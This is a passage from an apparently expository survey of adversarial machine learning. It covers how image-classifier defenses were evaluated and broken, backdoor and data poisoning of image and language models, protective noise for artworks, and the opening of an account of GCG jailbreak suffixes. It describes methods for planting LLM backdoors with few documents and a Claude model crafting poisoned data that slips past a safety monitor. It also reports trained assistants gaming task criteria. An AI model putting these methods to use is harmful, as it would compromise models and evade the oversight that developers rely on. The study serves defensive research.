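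Three items on the list concern naive changes. Testers should rotate and shift the pictures, apply common corruptions that imitate what happens to real photographs, and add random noise of increasing strength. They should not train the defense on these changes, because that would spoil the test. But Carlini and colleagues recommend the three only for defenses claimed to be robust in general, and they name adversarial training as one that is not. A designer who claims robustness only within ε can therefore follow the list without running any of these tests.

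The buyer of a defended system therefore has to notice what the threat model omits. Carlini and colleagues also called their list neither necessary nor sufficient, since they expected some useless defenses to pass it and some of the strongest known defenses did not satisfy every item. They thought independent re-evaluation would still be worthwhile if everybody followed the list, and estimated that only one paper re-examined old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

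### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers tried an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The thirteen defenses they broke came from this period of better testing. Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

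Some of the defenses took little effort to break. One defense trained several models to disagree with each other, and its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR10 after an attack of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per picture to 7%. An existing attack of a different type, repeated a few times, brought it to zero. The original paper had listed many attacks, but several were nearly identical, so they failed together.

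Another defense held up well against standard gradient attacks but failed against a naive attack that used random noise. The defense combined three networks, drew random internal values for each possible label, and added up four scores to reach an answer. Tramèr and colleagues tried the noise with many restarts, and after a few thousand tries accuracy on MNIST had dropped below 50%. They found that the noise hardly mattered, because the defense was so random that it mislabeled an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time.

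An attacker could therefore submit the same unmodified picture repeatedly. At those rates, 7 to 14 submissions give an even chance of a mistake. This is easier than the test set attack because the attacker can choose a particular picture and needs no others. The designers could reduce the problem by averaging over more random draws, but this would make answers slower. Averaging would not have made the defense secure, since a gradient attack on the one score that mattered brought accuracy below 5%. Still, a tester who had run the program twice on each picture might have noticed that something was wrong.

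A third defense, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately masked gradients. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can change which values are kept and make the output jump. Its designers assumed that gradient attacks are always the strongest and that an attacker without useful gradients would fail. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by sampling 20,000 random points around each image and averaging the local gradients. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

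An adaptive test catches a defense that works only against attacks designed for something else. Its quality depends on how hard the tester tries, and a designer who has spent a year on a defense may not try very hard to break it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make test results independent of the tester's effort. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

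The two gradient-descent attacks try to increase different quantities, and this difference can determine the result. Attacks usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its gradient shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. Multiplying all the model's internal scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but pushes p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any rescaling cancels out. On one CIFAR10 model, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under a version of the alternative aimed at specific wrong labels.

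Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for the other it was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models, and the largest was from 64% to zero. Several defenses whose designers had claimed record scores were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' original defense.

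Square Attack, the random-search attack in the set, alone reduced accuracy below the designers' reported figures on all nine MNIST models. For the MNIST defense of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack and 90.6% under the gradient-descent attacks. These results show that the gradient is of little use against some defenses, though Square Attack is still an optimized attack because an algorithm chooses each change by its effect on the model.

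Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and results for the K-Winners-Take-All defense show why further testing is still needed. AutoAttack cut the accuracy of one version from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, enough to show that the original evaluation was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for the defense and cut a similar version's accuracy to almost zero. An automatic test catches careless evaluations with little effort, but it can still miss some of the weaknesses of an unusual defense.

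RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses that began in 2020, made AutoAttack the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a leaderboard of more than 120 models that lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known figure, so results can be corrected when a later, tailored attack does better. The ranking made it much harder to publish a broken defense as the new leader. But *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) still reported that most published defenses had failed against stronger attacks, and that methods with a mathematical guarantee were less robust than adversarial training.

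All four attacks in AutoAttack keep their changes to an image within a fixed limit, ε. A high score is good evidence that a defense resists noise within that limit, probably the best evidence a standard test can give, but it doesn't show whether the defense can handle a rotated image.

### Why robustness to one change can cost robustness to another

Testing with only one kind of change is a limitation because resistance to it may not carry over to others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks it can't. Their simplest example uses the same artificial task as their result on rotation, with one strong clue and many weak ones, but the attackers use two kinds of pixel noise.

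Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong clue, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak clues follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. If d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is only 0.03, but the sign of the weak clues' sum matches y 99.9% of the time.

A "spread" attacker may change every clue by up to 2η, or 0.06 in the example. This can move the mean of every weak clue from ηy to −ηy, so that they all point to the wrong label, while the strong clue hardly changes. A "concentrated" attacker may change the clues by a total of 2. This has very little effect when spread over 10,000 weak clues, but when applied to x₀ alone it turns +1 into −1 or the reverse.

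After the spread attack, an input with label +1 has weak clues with mean −η and a strong clue that is +1 with probability p. After the concentrated attack, an input with label −1 also has weak clues with mean −η, and its strong clue, now flipped, is also +1 with probability p. The two inputs follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and whichever label it gives is wrong for one of them. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 1 and average at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

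Tramèr and Boneh also found a trade-off on real pictures, though a milder one. A CIFAR10 model trained against noise spread across many pixels kept 71.0% accuracy under that noise. When the attacker could choose for each picture between spread noise and noise concentrated on fewer pixels, accuracy fell to 16.4%. Training on both kinds raised it to 61.1%. Separate models, each trained for one kind, suggest that about 66% would have been possible without any trade-off. A designer who knew which second kind of noise to expect could therefore have avoided most of the loss.

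On MNIST, training against three kinds of noise produced a new case of gradient masking. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero, and the model learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. This stops spread noise, which can't lift a black pixel over the threshold. Concentrated noise can, but a gradient attack has no gradient to follow until a pixel crosses the threshold, because smaller changes don't affect the model's output. The model appeared to resist all three kinds of noise under gradient attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The masking arose during training, without anyone designing it, because it was an easy way to lower the measured loss.

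Rotations allow a similar shortcut. When a program rotates a CIFAR10 picture, it fills the empty corners with black. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a system could send pictures with black corners to a rotation-trained model and all others to a noise-trained model. This system would get the best possible average score on their benchmark, but an attacker could defeat it by cropping the corners away. Tramèr and Boneh's trained models didn't learn this shortcut, but the benchmark would reward it, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model is robust to rotation.

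### Fog, contrast and changes that should matter

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained models on common corruptions, such as fog, that can occur without an attacker. They found that training against bounded noise improved accuracy under some corruptions, such as added noise and blur, but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast. A plausible reason is that fog and low contrast alter large areas smoothly, whereas the training noise varies from pixel to pixel. An average over all corruptions could hide the loss on fog, because gains on several kinds of noise can outweigh it.

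The tester applies these corruptions without looking at the model, so the finding measures accidents more directly than attacks. But anyone with an image editor can lower a picture's contrast, and the obvious corruptions for a naive attacker to try first are those that a defended model handles worse than an undefended one.

A defense can also become too stable. One of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined was supposed to keep over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker altered up to 55 pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown in 2019 that altering 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. A model that kept its original answer after such a change would be wrong, even if it scored well on robustness. In practice, this defense was about as easy to fool as an undefended model, taking a median of 14.8 altered pixels.

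Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that even defenses that worked could miss meaningful changes to an image. They altered digits slightly so that people saw a different digit, but models with adversarial training or a mathematical guarantee still gave the old label. The changes were within the ε for which the models were robust. This excessive invariance is a fault in the testing rule as much as in the models. Goodfellow had justified a small ε by arguing that the correct label can't change within it. Once ε is large enough for the label to change, the benchmark counts the right answer as an error, and defenses score better by ignoring changes they should detect.

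Lowering ε would exclude these changes, but it would also move the test even further from rotations.

### Testing for changes nobody trained on

The remaining option is to test a defense on changes its designers did not prepare for. Kang and colleagues had already found in 2019 that ImageNet models trained against one type of pixel noise were not robust to others. Kang, Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark for such tests in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which first appeared in 2019 and has since grown. Its attacks include patterns that resemble fog or snow. Designers are meant to leave the benchmark's attacks out of training, so that the score reflects how well robustness carries over to attacks the model has not seen.

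These attacks are unforeseen but not naive, because an algorithm adjusts the fog to do the most damage to the model under test. This makes the benchmark harsher than real weather, so a defense that passes probably deserves some trust. But an optimizer can get stuck on one fog pattern and miss more damaging ones, as it can with rotations. Testers therefore still need random fog as well as optimized fog, just as they need random noise as well as a gradient attack.

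Common corruptions cover the unsophisticated image changes, and RobustBench ranks models on them separately from bounded noise. Tramèr and Boneh cite two studies in which no single classifier did best on every corruption. A buyer who reads only one ranking may pick a model that does badly on another.

As of 2026, no standard test for unforeseen image changes seems to have authority close to AutoAttack's. Part of the reason is that bounded noise remains largely unsolved, as *Position* observed in 2025, and researchers have kept working on the problem they can score. A published list of unforeseen changes also soon becomes outdated, because designers read it and some add the changes to their training data. The list then measures how well a defense handles expected changes.

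## Poisoned training data and protected artworks, 2018 to 2026

The attacks on image classifiers covered so far target trained models, whereas a poisoner tampers with the data a model will learn from. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by adding a small red square to 1% of the training pictures and relabeling those pictures as one chosen class. A model with a successful backdoor is about as accurate on ordinary pictures as it would be without one, so its test score doesn't reveal the backdoor. Anyone who knows about the square can then add it to a picture and get the chosen label.

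Defenders against data poisoning ought to benefit from acting second. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that the poisoner has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Artists who add protective noise to their pictures lack this advantage, because they publish first and a forger can then take months to find a way around the noise.

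### How filters and detectors find poison

Statisticians have long studied data in which a share 1 − ε comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. If the clean values follow a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the mean almost certainly doesn't belong. Nobody has a comparable description of ordinary photographs, so defenders look for outliers inside a trained model instead. (Filters for text prompts, which came later, also rely on attacks looking statistically odd.)

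The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its representation of each picture, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a label. For each class, the defender checks whether these representations form one cluster or two. Pictures of cats usually form one. If a poisoner has added other pictures to the class, the class tends to split in two, because the model recognizes the cats by their features and the poisoned pictures by the trigger. The defender deletes the suspect cluster and trains a new model on what remains. Spectral Signatures (2018), Activation Clustering (2019), SCAn and SPECTRE (both 2021) are detectors of this type. They assume that the representations of clean and poisoned pictures separate, which Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

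In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches a finished model for a small pattern that makes it give pictures of any class the same label. Neural Cleanse (2019), a well-known version, assumes that real triggers are small, so it treats a label as suspicious if a tiny pattern can produce it on almost any picture.

Khaddaj and colleagues went through these and other defenses and found that each depends on an assumption an attacker can violate:

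| Defense | Assumption | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering internal representations | The model represents poisoned and clean pictures differently | Poison designed to mix with the clean pictures |
| Trigger reconstruction | The trigger is small or has a known form | A larger, natural-looking object |
| Removing examples that don't help with clean data | Poison never improves accuracy on clean pictures | Some poisoned pictures with correct labels |
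| Combining models so that a few changed examples can't alter the answer | Common features are enough for good accuracy | More poison than the guarantee covers |

They argue that some assumption is unavoidable. To show this, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" for other things wearing hats. It would be hard to justify a filter that removed these pictures but kept a genuine photograph of a cat in a hat.

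An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes the answer "deer" more likely. This attack is naive in almost every sense, although someone has to notice the association first. A perfect poison filter would not remove this weakness, because the training data contains no poison.

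Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with some feature when k training pictures have that feature. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. A picture of a rare dog breed changes the model's accuracy on that breed a lot, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. To estimate the strength of the red square, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector, which uses a cheaper approximation, removes the training pictures that contain the strongest feature. If the trigger isn't the strongest, they argue, some other feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to single out the attacker's. That is a sensible way to define the detection problem, but the attacker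 can still use the other feature.

### Sunglasses and faint overlays

Most early work on backdoors used digital triggers, such as a block of pixels that the attacker inserts into an image file. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary objects could serve as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then trained face recognition models on the resulting 3,205 photographs, labeling some of those that showed a particular object as one chosen person.

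When a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned, six of the seven objects worked well. Someone wearing the sunglasses passed as the chosen person 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of model. The lowest rate for these six objects was 81%, for white tape on one model. Earrings worked only 58% to 85% of the time and made the models less accurate on ordinary photographs. Wenger and colleagues traced the earrings' poor results to the models' reliance on the center of the face.

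They also tried four defenses: Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which examines inputs while the model is in use. None performed as expected. They say this is mainly because the defenses rely on poisoned and clean inputs producing different behavior inside the model, and the physical triggers did not produce a clear enough difference.

Wearing sunglasses is a naive attack, but preparing it required extensive access to the training data. The attacker had to supply 15% to 25% of that data, with false labels, including photographs of people in the dataset wearing the sunglasses. The small dataset may also have made detection harder. Each person had about 43 clean training pictures, so a poisoning rate of 25% put about 143 poisoned pictures under the chosen person's name. A filter that removes the smaller group in a class would therefore remove the genuine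 photographs.

The comparison by Qi and colleagues involves far less poison, 150 pictures in CIFAR-10. They tested four detectors against six existing attacks and two of their own. This table gives the percentage of poisoned pictures that each detector removed, for four of the existing attacks and both new ones:

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
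| BadNet: a patch of pixels | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend: a faint image laid over the picture | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| ISSBA: a separate invisible trigger for each picture | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| TaCT: a trigger meant for one class of pictures | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive version of Blend | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive version of the patch | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

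Blend is a 2017 attack whose poisoned pictures anyone can make with an image editor. SCAn removed none of them, though it caught 92% of the pictures from ISSBA, a much more elaborate attack published in 2021. After a model was retrained on the data SCAn had cleaned, Blend still worked 88% of the time and ISSBA 1%. A designer who tested SCAn only on the more advanced attacks would have missed this failure.

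The result depends on how far apart the poisoned and clean pictures lie in the model's internal representation, not just on the attack's simplicity. BadNet is just as crude, yet every detector caught nearly all of its pictures. On a scale where higher scores mean wider separation, BadNet scored 0.47 and Blend scored 0.26, the lowest of the six existing attacks. SPECTRE, the strongest detector, stopped all six.

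To get past SPECTRE, Qi and colleagues had to design attacks against this whole family of detectors. They left correct labels on some of the pictures that contained the trigger. The trigger alone then no longer predicted the chosen class, so the model had to use the rest of the picture too, which brought the poisoned pictures closer to the clean ones. This also weakens the backdoor, so they used weaker, varied triggers in the training data and the full trigger during the attack. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the adaptive version of Blend still succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 76.5% with no defense.

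Both parts of the design were necessary. SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to 9% when the correctly labeled pictures were left out, and to about 33% when the weaker, varied triggers were left out. These attacks are adaptive, not naive, and designing them took skill, but making the poisoned pictures still takes only simple image editing.

### Using less poison

A poisoner can also poison less of the training data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied a popular way to remove a backdoor from a finished model by training either the whole model or only its last layer a little more on clean data. They tested four types of backdoor on CIFAR-10, varying the share of poisoned training pictures from 20% down to 0.5%.

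When poison made up 10% or more of the data, retraining the last layer cut the success rate of every attack to below 5%. At 1% and 0.5%, it didn't help, and the average success rate across the four attacks and both poison rates was 90% before retraining and 91% after. Retraining the whole model lowered that average only to 74%. At the 1% poison rate, the simple pixel patch succeeded 100% of the time with no defense and 99.8% of the time after the whole model was retrained.

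Min and colleagues plotted the models' internal representations to find out why. At a 10% rate, the poisoned pictures formed a separate group, so changing the last layer was enough to disconnect them from the attacker's label. At 1%, they were mixed in with clean pictures of the target class. The last layer could not separate them, and ordinary retraining changed the representation too little to help.

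Lowering the poisoning rate closely fits the pattern of naive attacks. It takes no skill, computation or knowledge of the defense, and it saves the attacker work. A defender who tested only at a 10% rate would have concluded that the treatment worked.

The weakness was also fixable. Replacing the last layer with random values and retraining only the earlier layers brought the average success rate down to 15%, at a cost of about 3 points of accuracy on clean pictures. The full method adds a penalty to the usual training loss L:

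minimize L + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w held fixed.

Here w₀ is the weights of the compromised last layer, w is the weights of the new one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when w and w₀ point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes the new layer away from the old one. The earlier layers then have to change to keep the labels right. The method worked with as few as 50 clean pictures.

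Using less poison doesn't defeat every defense. When Qi and colleagues cut the Blend attack from 150 poisoned pictures to 50, SPECTRE still found 84% of them, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 8.7%. Their own adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned pictures, so a test with a lot of poison can overstate how well a detector works.

One comparison in text classification goes against the pattern. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) compares a plain attack, which inserts a rare word into sentences and gives them false labels, with an optimized one. The optimized attack keeps the labels correct but first rewrites each sentence until a classifier misclassifies it.

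The defenses worked about equally well against the plain and optimized attacks. On movie reviews, paraphrasing the training sentences cut the plain attack's success rate from 100% to 35.3% and the optimized attack's to 35.8%. The best defense, which combines many models trained on separate parts of the data, cut them to 13.6% and 13.3%. Testing only the optimized attack would therefore have accurately shown how well these defenses worked against the plain one. The results were probably so close because both attacks used the same rare word as the trigger.

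### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers usually describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. This can be badly misleading for language models, because larger models are trained on more text, so an attacker has to produce much more poisoned text to reach the same percentage.

Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever it reads a certain phrase. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of data and poison, with three runs per setting.

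A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text has visibly broken down, and the backdoors caused increases of over 200.

These 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1%. For the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed. For the smallest, it would be about 7,000, or 29 times as many. A test at a fixed percentage therefore overstates how many documents an attacker needs,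 especially for larger models.

Testing with a fixed percentage of poison may also make detection look too easy. A detector that searches for clusters has far more evidence if the tester plants 155,000 poisoned documents instead of 250. This is an inference from the image experiments, since Souly and colleagues didn't test any filters or detectors. The image experiments can't settle it either, because Min and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed while they lowered the percentage of poison, so the number of poisoned pictures fell too.

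The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues further trained finished chat models. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service.

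The gibberish attack is naive in that its documents need only ordinary text and random tokens, with no optimization. Getting 250 documents into a training set also seems feasible when developers collect text from the public web. But a filter might easily catch a document that turns into gibberish halfway through. Producing gibberish is also fairly harmless, and more complex behaviors may need more poisoned documents. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

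### Poison that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data to poisoned training data strengthens the poison's effect instead of diluting it. They told a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They then trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The second copy never answered in German afterward, even when a prompt included the name.

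They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never when it didn't. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can attach the hidden habit to either one. It tends to attach it to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the habit rule that out and leave only the name. In their simplified model, the share of the habit that appears in conversation is

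L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 as the clean task becomes more like the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples transmit 3% of the habit on their own and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples.

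The same thing happened when the poisoned examples showed a more worrying behavior, in which an assistant gamed the criteria for a task after being instructed to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when given that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With a normal instruction, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

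An auditor who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore find nothing, and the developer's own clean data would then complete the backdoor. The attacker needs no optimization, but has to choose the trigger and make sure the clean data resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In their language experiments, they used two small models and almost always trained only a small set of added weights. They didn't test pretraining. With enough poison, one of the two models learned the habit without any clean data.

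Screening each example for suspicious content also has limits, at least against an adaptive attacker. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a safety monitor. The attack was adaptive because Claude could test its data on the monitor and revise it. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

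### Artworks with protective noise

Some artists protect their work with a kind of poisoning. A forger can train a text-to-image model further on a few of an artist's pictures and have it produce new ones in that artist's style. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add optimized noise to pictures before the artist publishes them, so that a model trained on those pictures learns the style badly. Together the tools have had millions of downloads.

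The image generators in question first use an encoder to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. Glaze makes a copy of the artist's picture in a different style and looks for noise δ that moves the original's encoding toward the copy's. If x is the picture, E the encoder and t the encoding of the restyled copy, the tool solves

min over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − t‖², with the visible change kept below p.

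Glaze alters an artwork so that a person still sees the original style, while the model's encoder produces numbers that describe another one. Mist also attacks the encoder. Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake pictures of real people, targets a later stage that turns random noise into an image. All three defenses are themselves optimized attacks on somebody else's model.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested whether a forger with ordinary tools could get around the noise. They chose five historical artists, including Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper, and five contemporary artists whose work was probably rare in the original training data of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a freely available image generator. They protected 18 pictures per artist with each protection tool at its strongest settings, then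 trained the generator using only protected pictures.

They compared training directly on the protected pictures with four ways of treating the pictures or the model first:

- adding a little random noise to the pictures
- passing them through another image generator to clean them, a method called DiffPure
- adding random noise and then enlarging them with an AI upscaler, which they call Noisy Upscaling
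- IMPRESS++, a more complex method that needs access to the inside of the model

Each trained model generated images for ten prompts. Paid online judges saw each image next to one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five judges decided which had the higher quality, and five judged which fit the artist's style better. The success rate is the percentage of votes for the image made from protected work, so 50% means the judges couldn't tell which was better, and a rate near 0% means the protection worked. In the table, the first number in each cell is for quality and the second for style, averaged over the ten artists:

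| Forger's method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 11.6 / 21.8 | 22.2 / 30.8 | 9.0 / 19.4 |
| Random noise | 20.6 / 31.2 | 29.6 / 35.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 |
| DiffPure | 26.6 / 31.0 | 32.0 / 37.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2 / 28.6 | 35.4 / 27.8 | 37.4 / 31.6 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 45.0 / 44.0 | 39.4 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 44.2 |
| Best of the four | 56.6 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 51.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 |

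Noisy Upscaling did best against all three tools and came close to 50%. IMPRESS++, the most sophisticated of the four methods, did worse than Noisy Upscaling in every comparison. Even plain random noise, which takes no skill to add, roughly doubled the quality score against Mist.

A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best image, which raised every rate above 50%. The forger had four attempts at each image, with human judges choosing among them, while the model trained on unprotected art had only one, so the higher rates don't mean the protection improved the forgeries.

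### What the designers' own tests had missed

Glaze protected art less well than its designers had reported, even when no one tried to remove the noise. In the designers' evaluation, mimicry succeeded on 6% of protected pictures and failed on 4% of unprotected ones. When an image imitating protected art is compared with one imitating unprotected art, it should win only if it succeeds or the other fails, so these figures imply a success rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues measured success rates of 22% for quality and 31% for style without removing the noise.

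They attribute the difference mainly to the training script. They used a standard one from Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and hadn't chosen it to defeat Glaze. The Glaze team's script used a different software library, different settings, and apparently an older version of Stable Diffusion than the Glaze paper had stated. It also produced worse imitations from unprotected art, which means the team had tested its protection against a weak method of imitation. Using another popular script was enough to weaken that protection.

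Glaze's designers had also tested upscaling. They compressed the protected pictures as JPEG files, enlarged them with an AI upscaler, and reported that Glaze withstood this. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the blemishes left by JPEG compression. The upscaler's developers had trained it on pictures with random noise, so it could remove noise but not JPEG damage. Adding noise instead of compressing the pictures solved the problem. Mist's designers had similarly tested DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model, and a newer one did noticeably better.

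In both cases, the designers tried a poor version of roughly the right attack and took its failure as evidence that the defense worked. The same thing happened with many image classifiers, where a faulty gradient attack made a weak defense look strong. Here, a better attack needed no gradients, only the insight that an upscaler works best on the kind of damage it was trained to repair. Noisy Upscaling is only partly naive, because finding it took some understanding of the upscaler. Using it takes two standard tools, both of which existed before the protections did.

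The study is limited because its judges were not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in research that might expose weaknesses in tools they relied on, though a few agreed that the imitations of their own work succeeded. Lay judges may miss differences that an artist would notice at once, but they resemble the customers a forger might win over.

Protection also varied widely between artists. For one contemporary artist protected with Glaze, Noisy Upscaling reached 12% for quality and 30% for style, while for another it reached 54% and 58%. The model often imitated the better-protected artists badly even from unprotected work, so part of their apparent protection came from the model's limits. None of the tools shows artists how well it protects their style.

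The Glaze team had objected that an earlier attack, IMPRESS, was evaluated with automatic scores instead of human judges and worked poorly on living artists who aren't famous. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet both objections. With Noisy Upscaling, they measured nearly the same success rate for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 came out after the user study ended. Hönig and colleagues tested them on one artist's work and found that both added more visible noise, but Noisy Upscaling still removed it. They judged this by looking at the images and did not run a second user study. They shared their results with the developers before publication, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study.

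An update can't help with pictures that are already online, because even if the artist replaces a picture on a website, a forger may have saved the old copy or may find it in an archive. Even a protection that withstands every known method when a picture is published has to withstand the methods forgers develop later.

The same problem affects "unlearnable" images, an older idea from which these tools developed. These are photographs with small changes added so that a model trained on them learns little of use, for example to stop face recognition companies from exploiting pictures of people. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that converting such images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs could undo the protection. Greyscale removes any signal that depends on color, and JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice, which is where a designer would want to hide protective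 noise.

JPEG compression worked against unlearnable images, but in the Glaze team's test it failed when combined with upscaling. A designer who sees one simple transformation fail has learned very little about whether another will work, and a forger can try them all in an afternoon.

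## Filters against machine-written suffixes, 2023, and their audit in 2026

Designers of image defenses could assume that an attacker would make only small changes to a picture. That assumption doesn't hold for text, because usually nobody reads a prompt before the model does, and an attacker can add as much strange text as will fit. The first chatbot defenses relied instead on traces left by one optimized attack, GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

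### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG takes a harmful request, adds 20 filler tokens to the end, and improves them one at a time. It doesn't search for a harmful answer directly. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, because a model that starts this way usually continues. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the agreeable opening, the attack minimizes

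L(s) = −log p(y | x, s).

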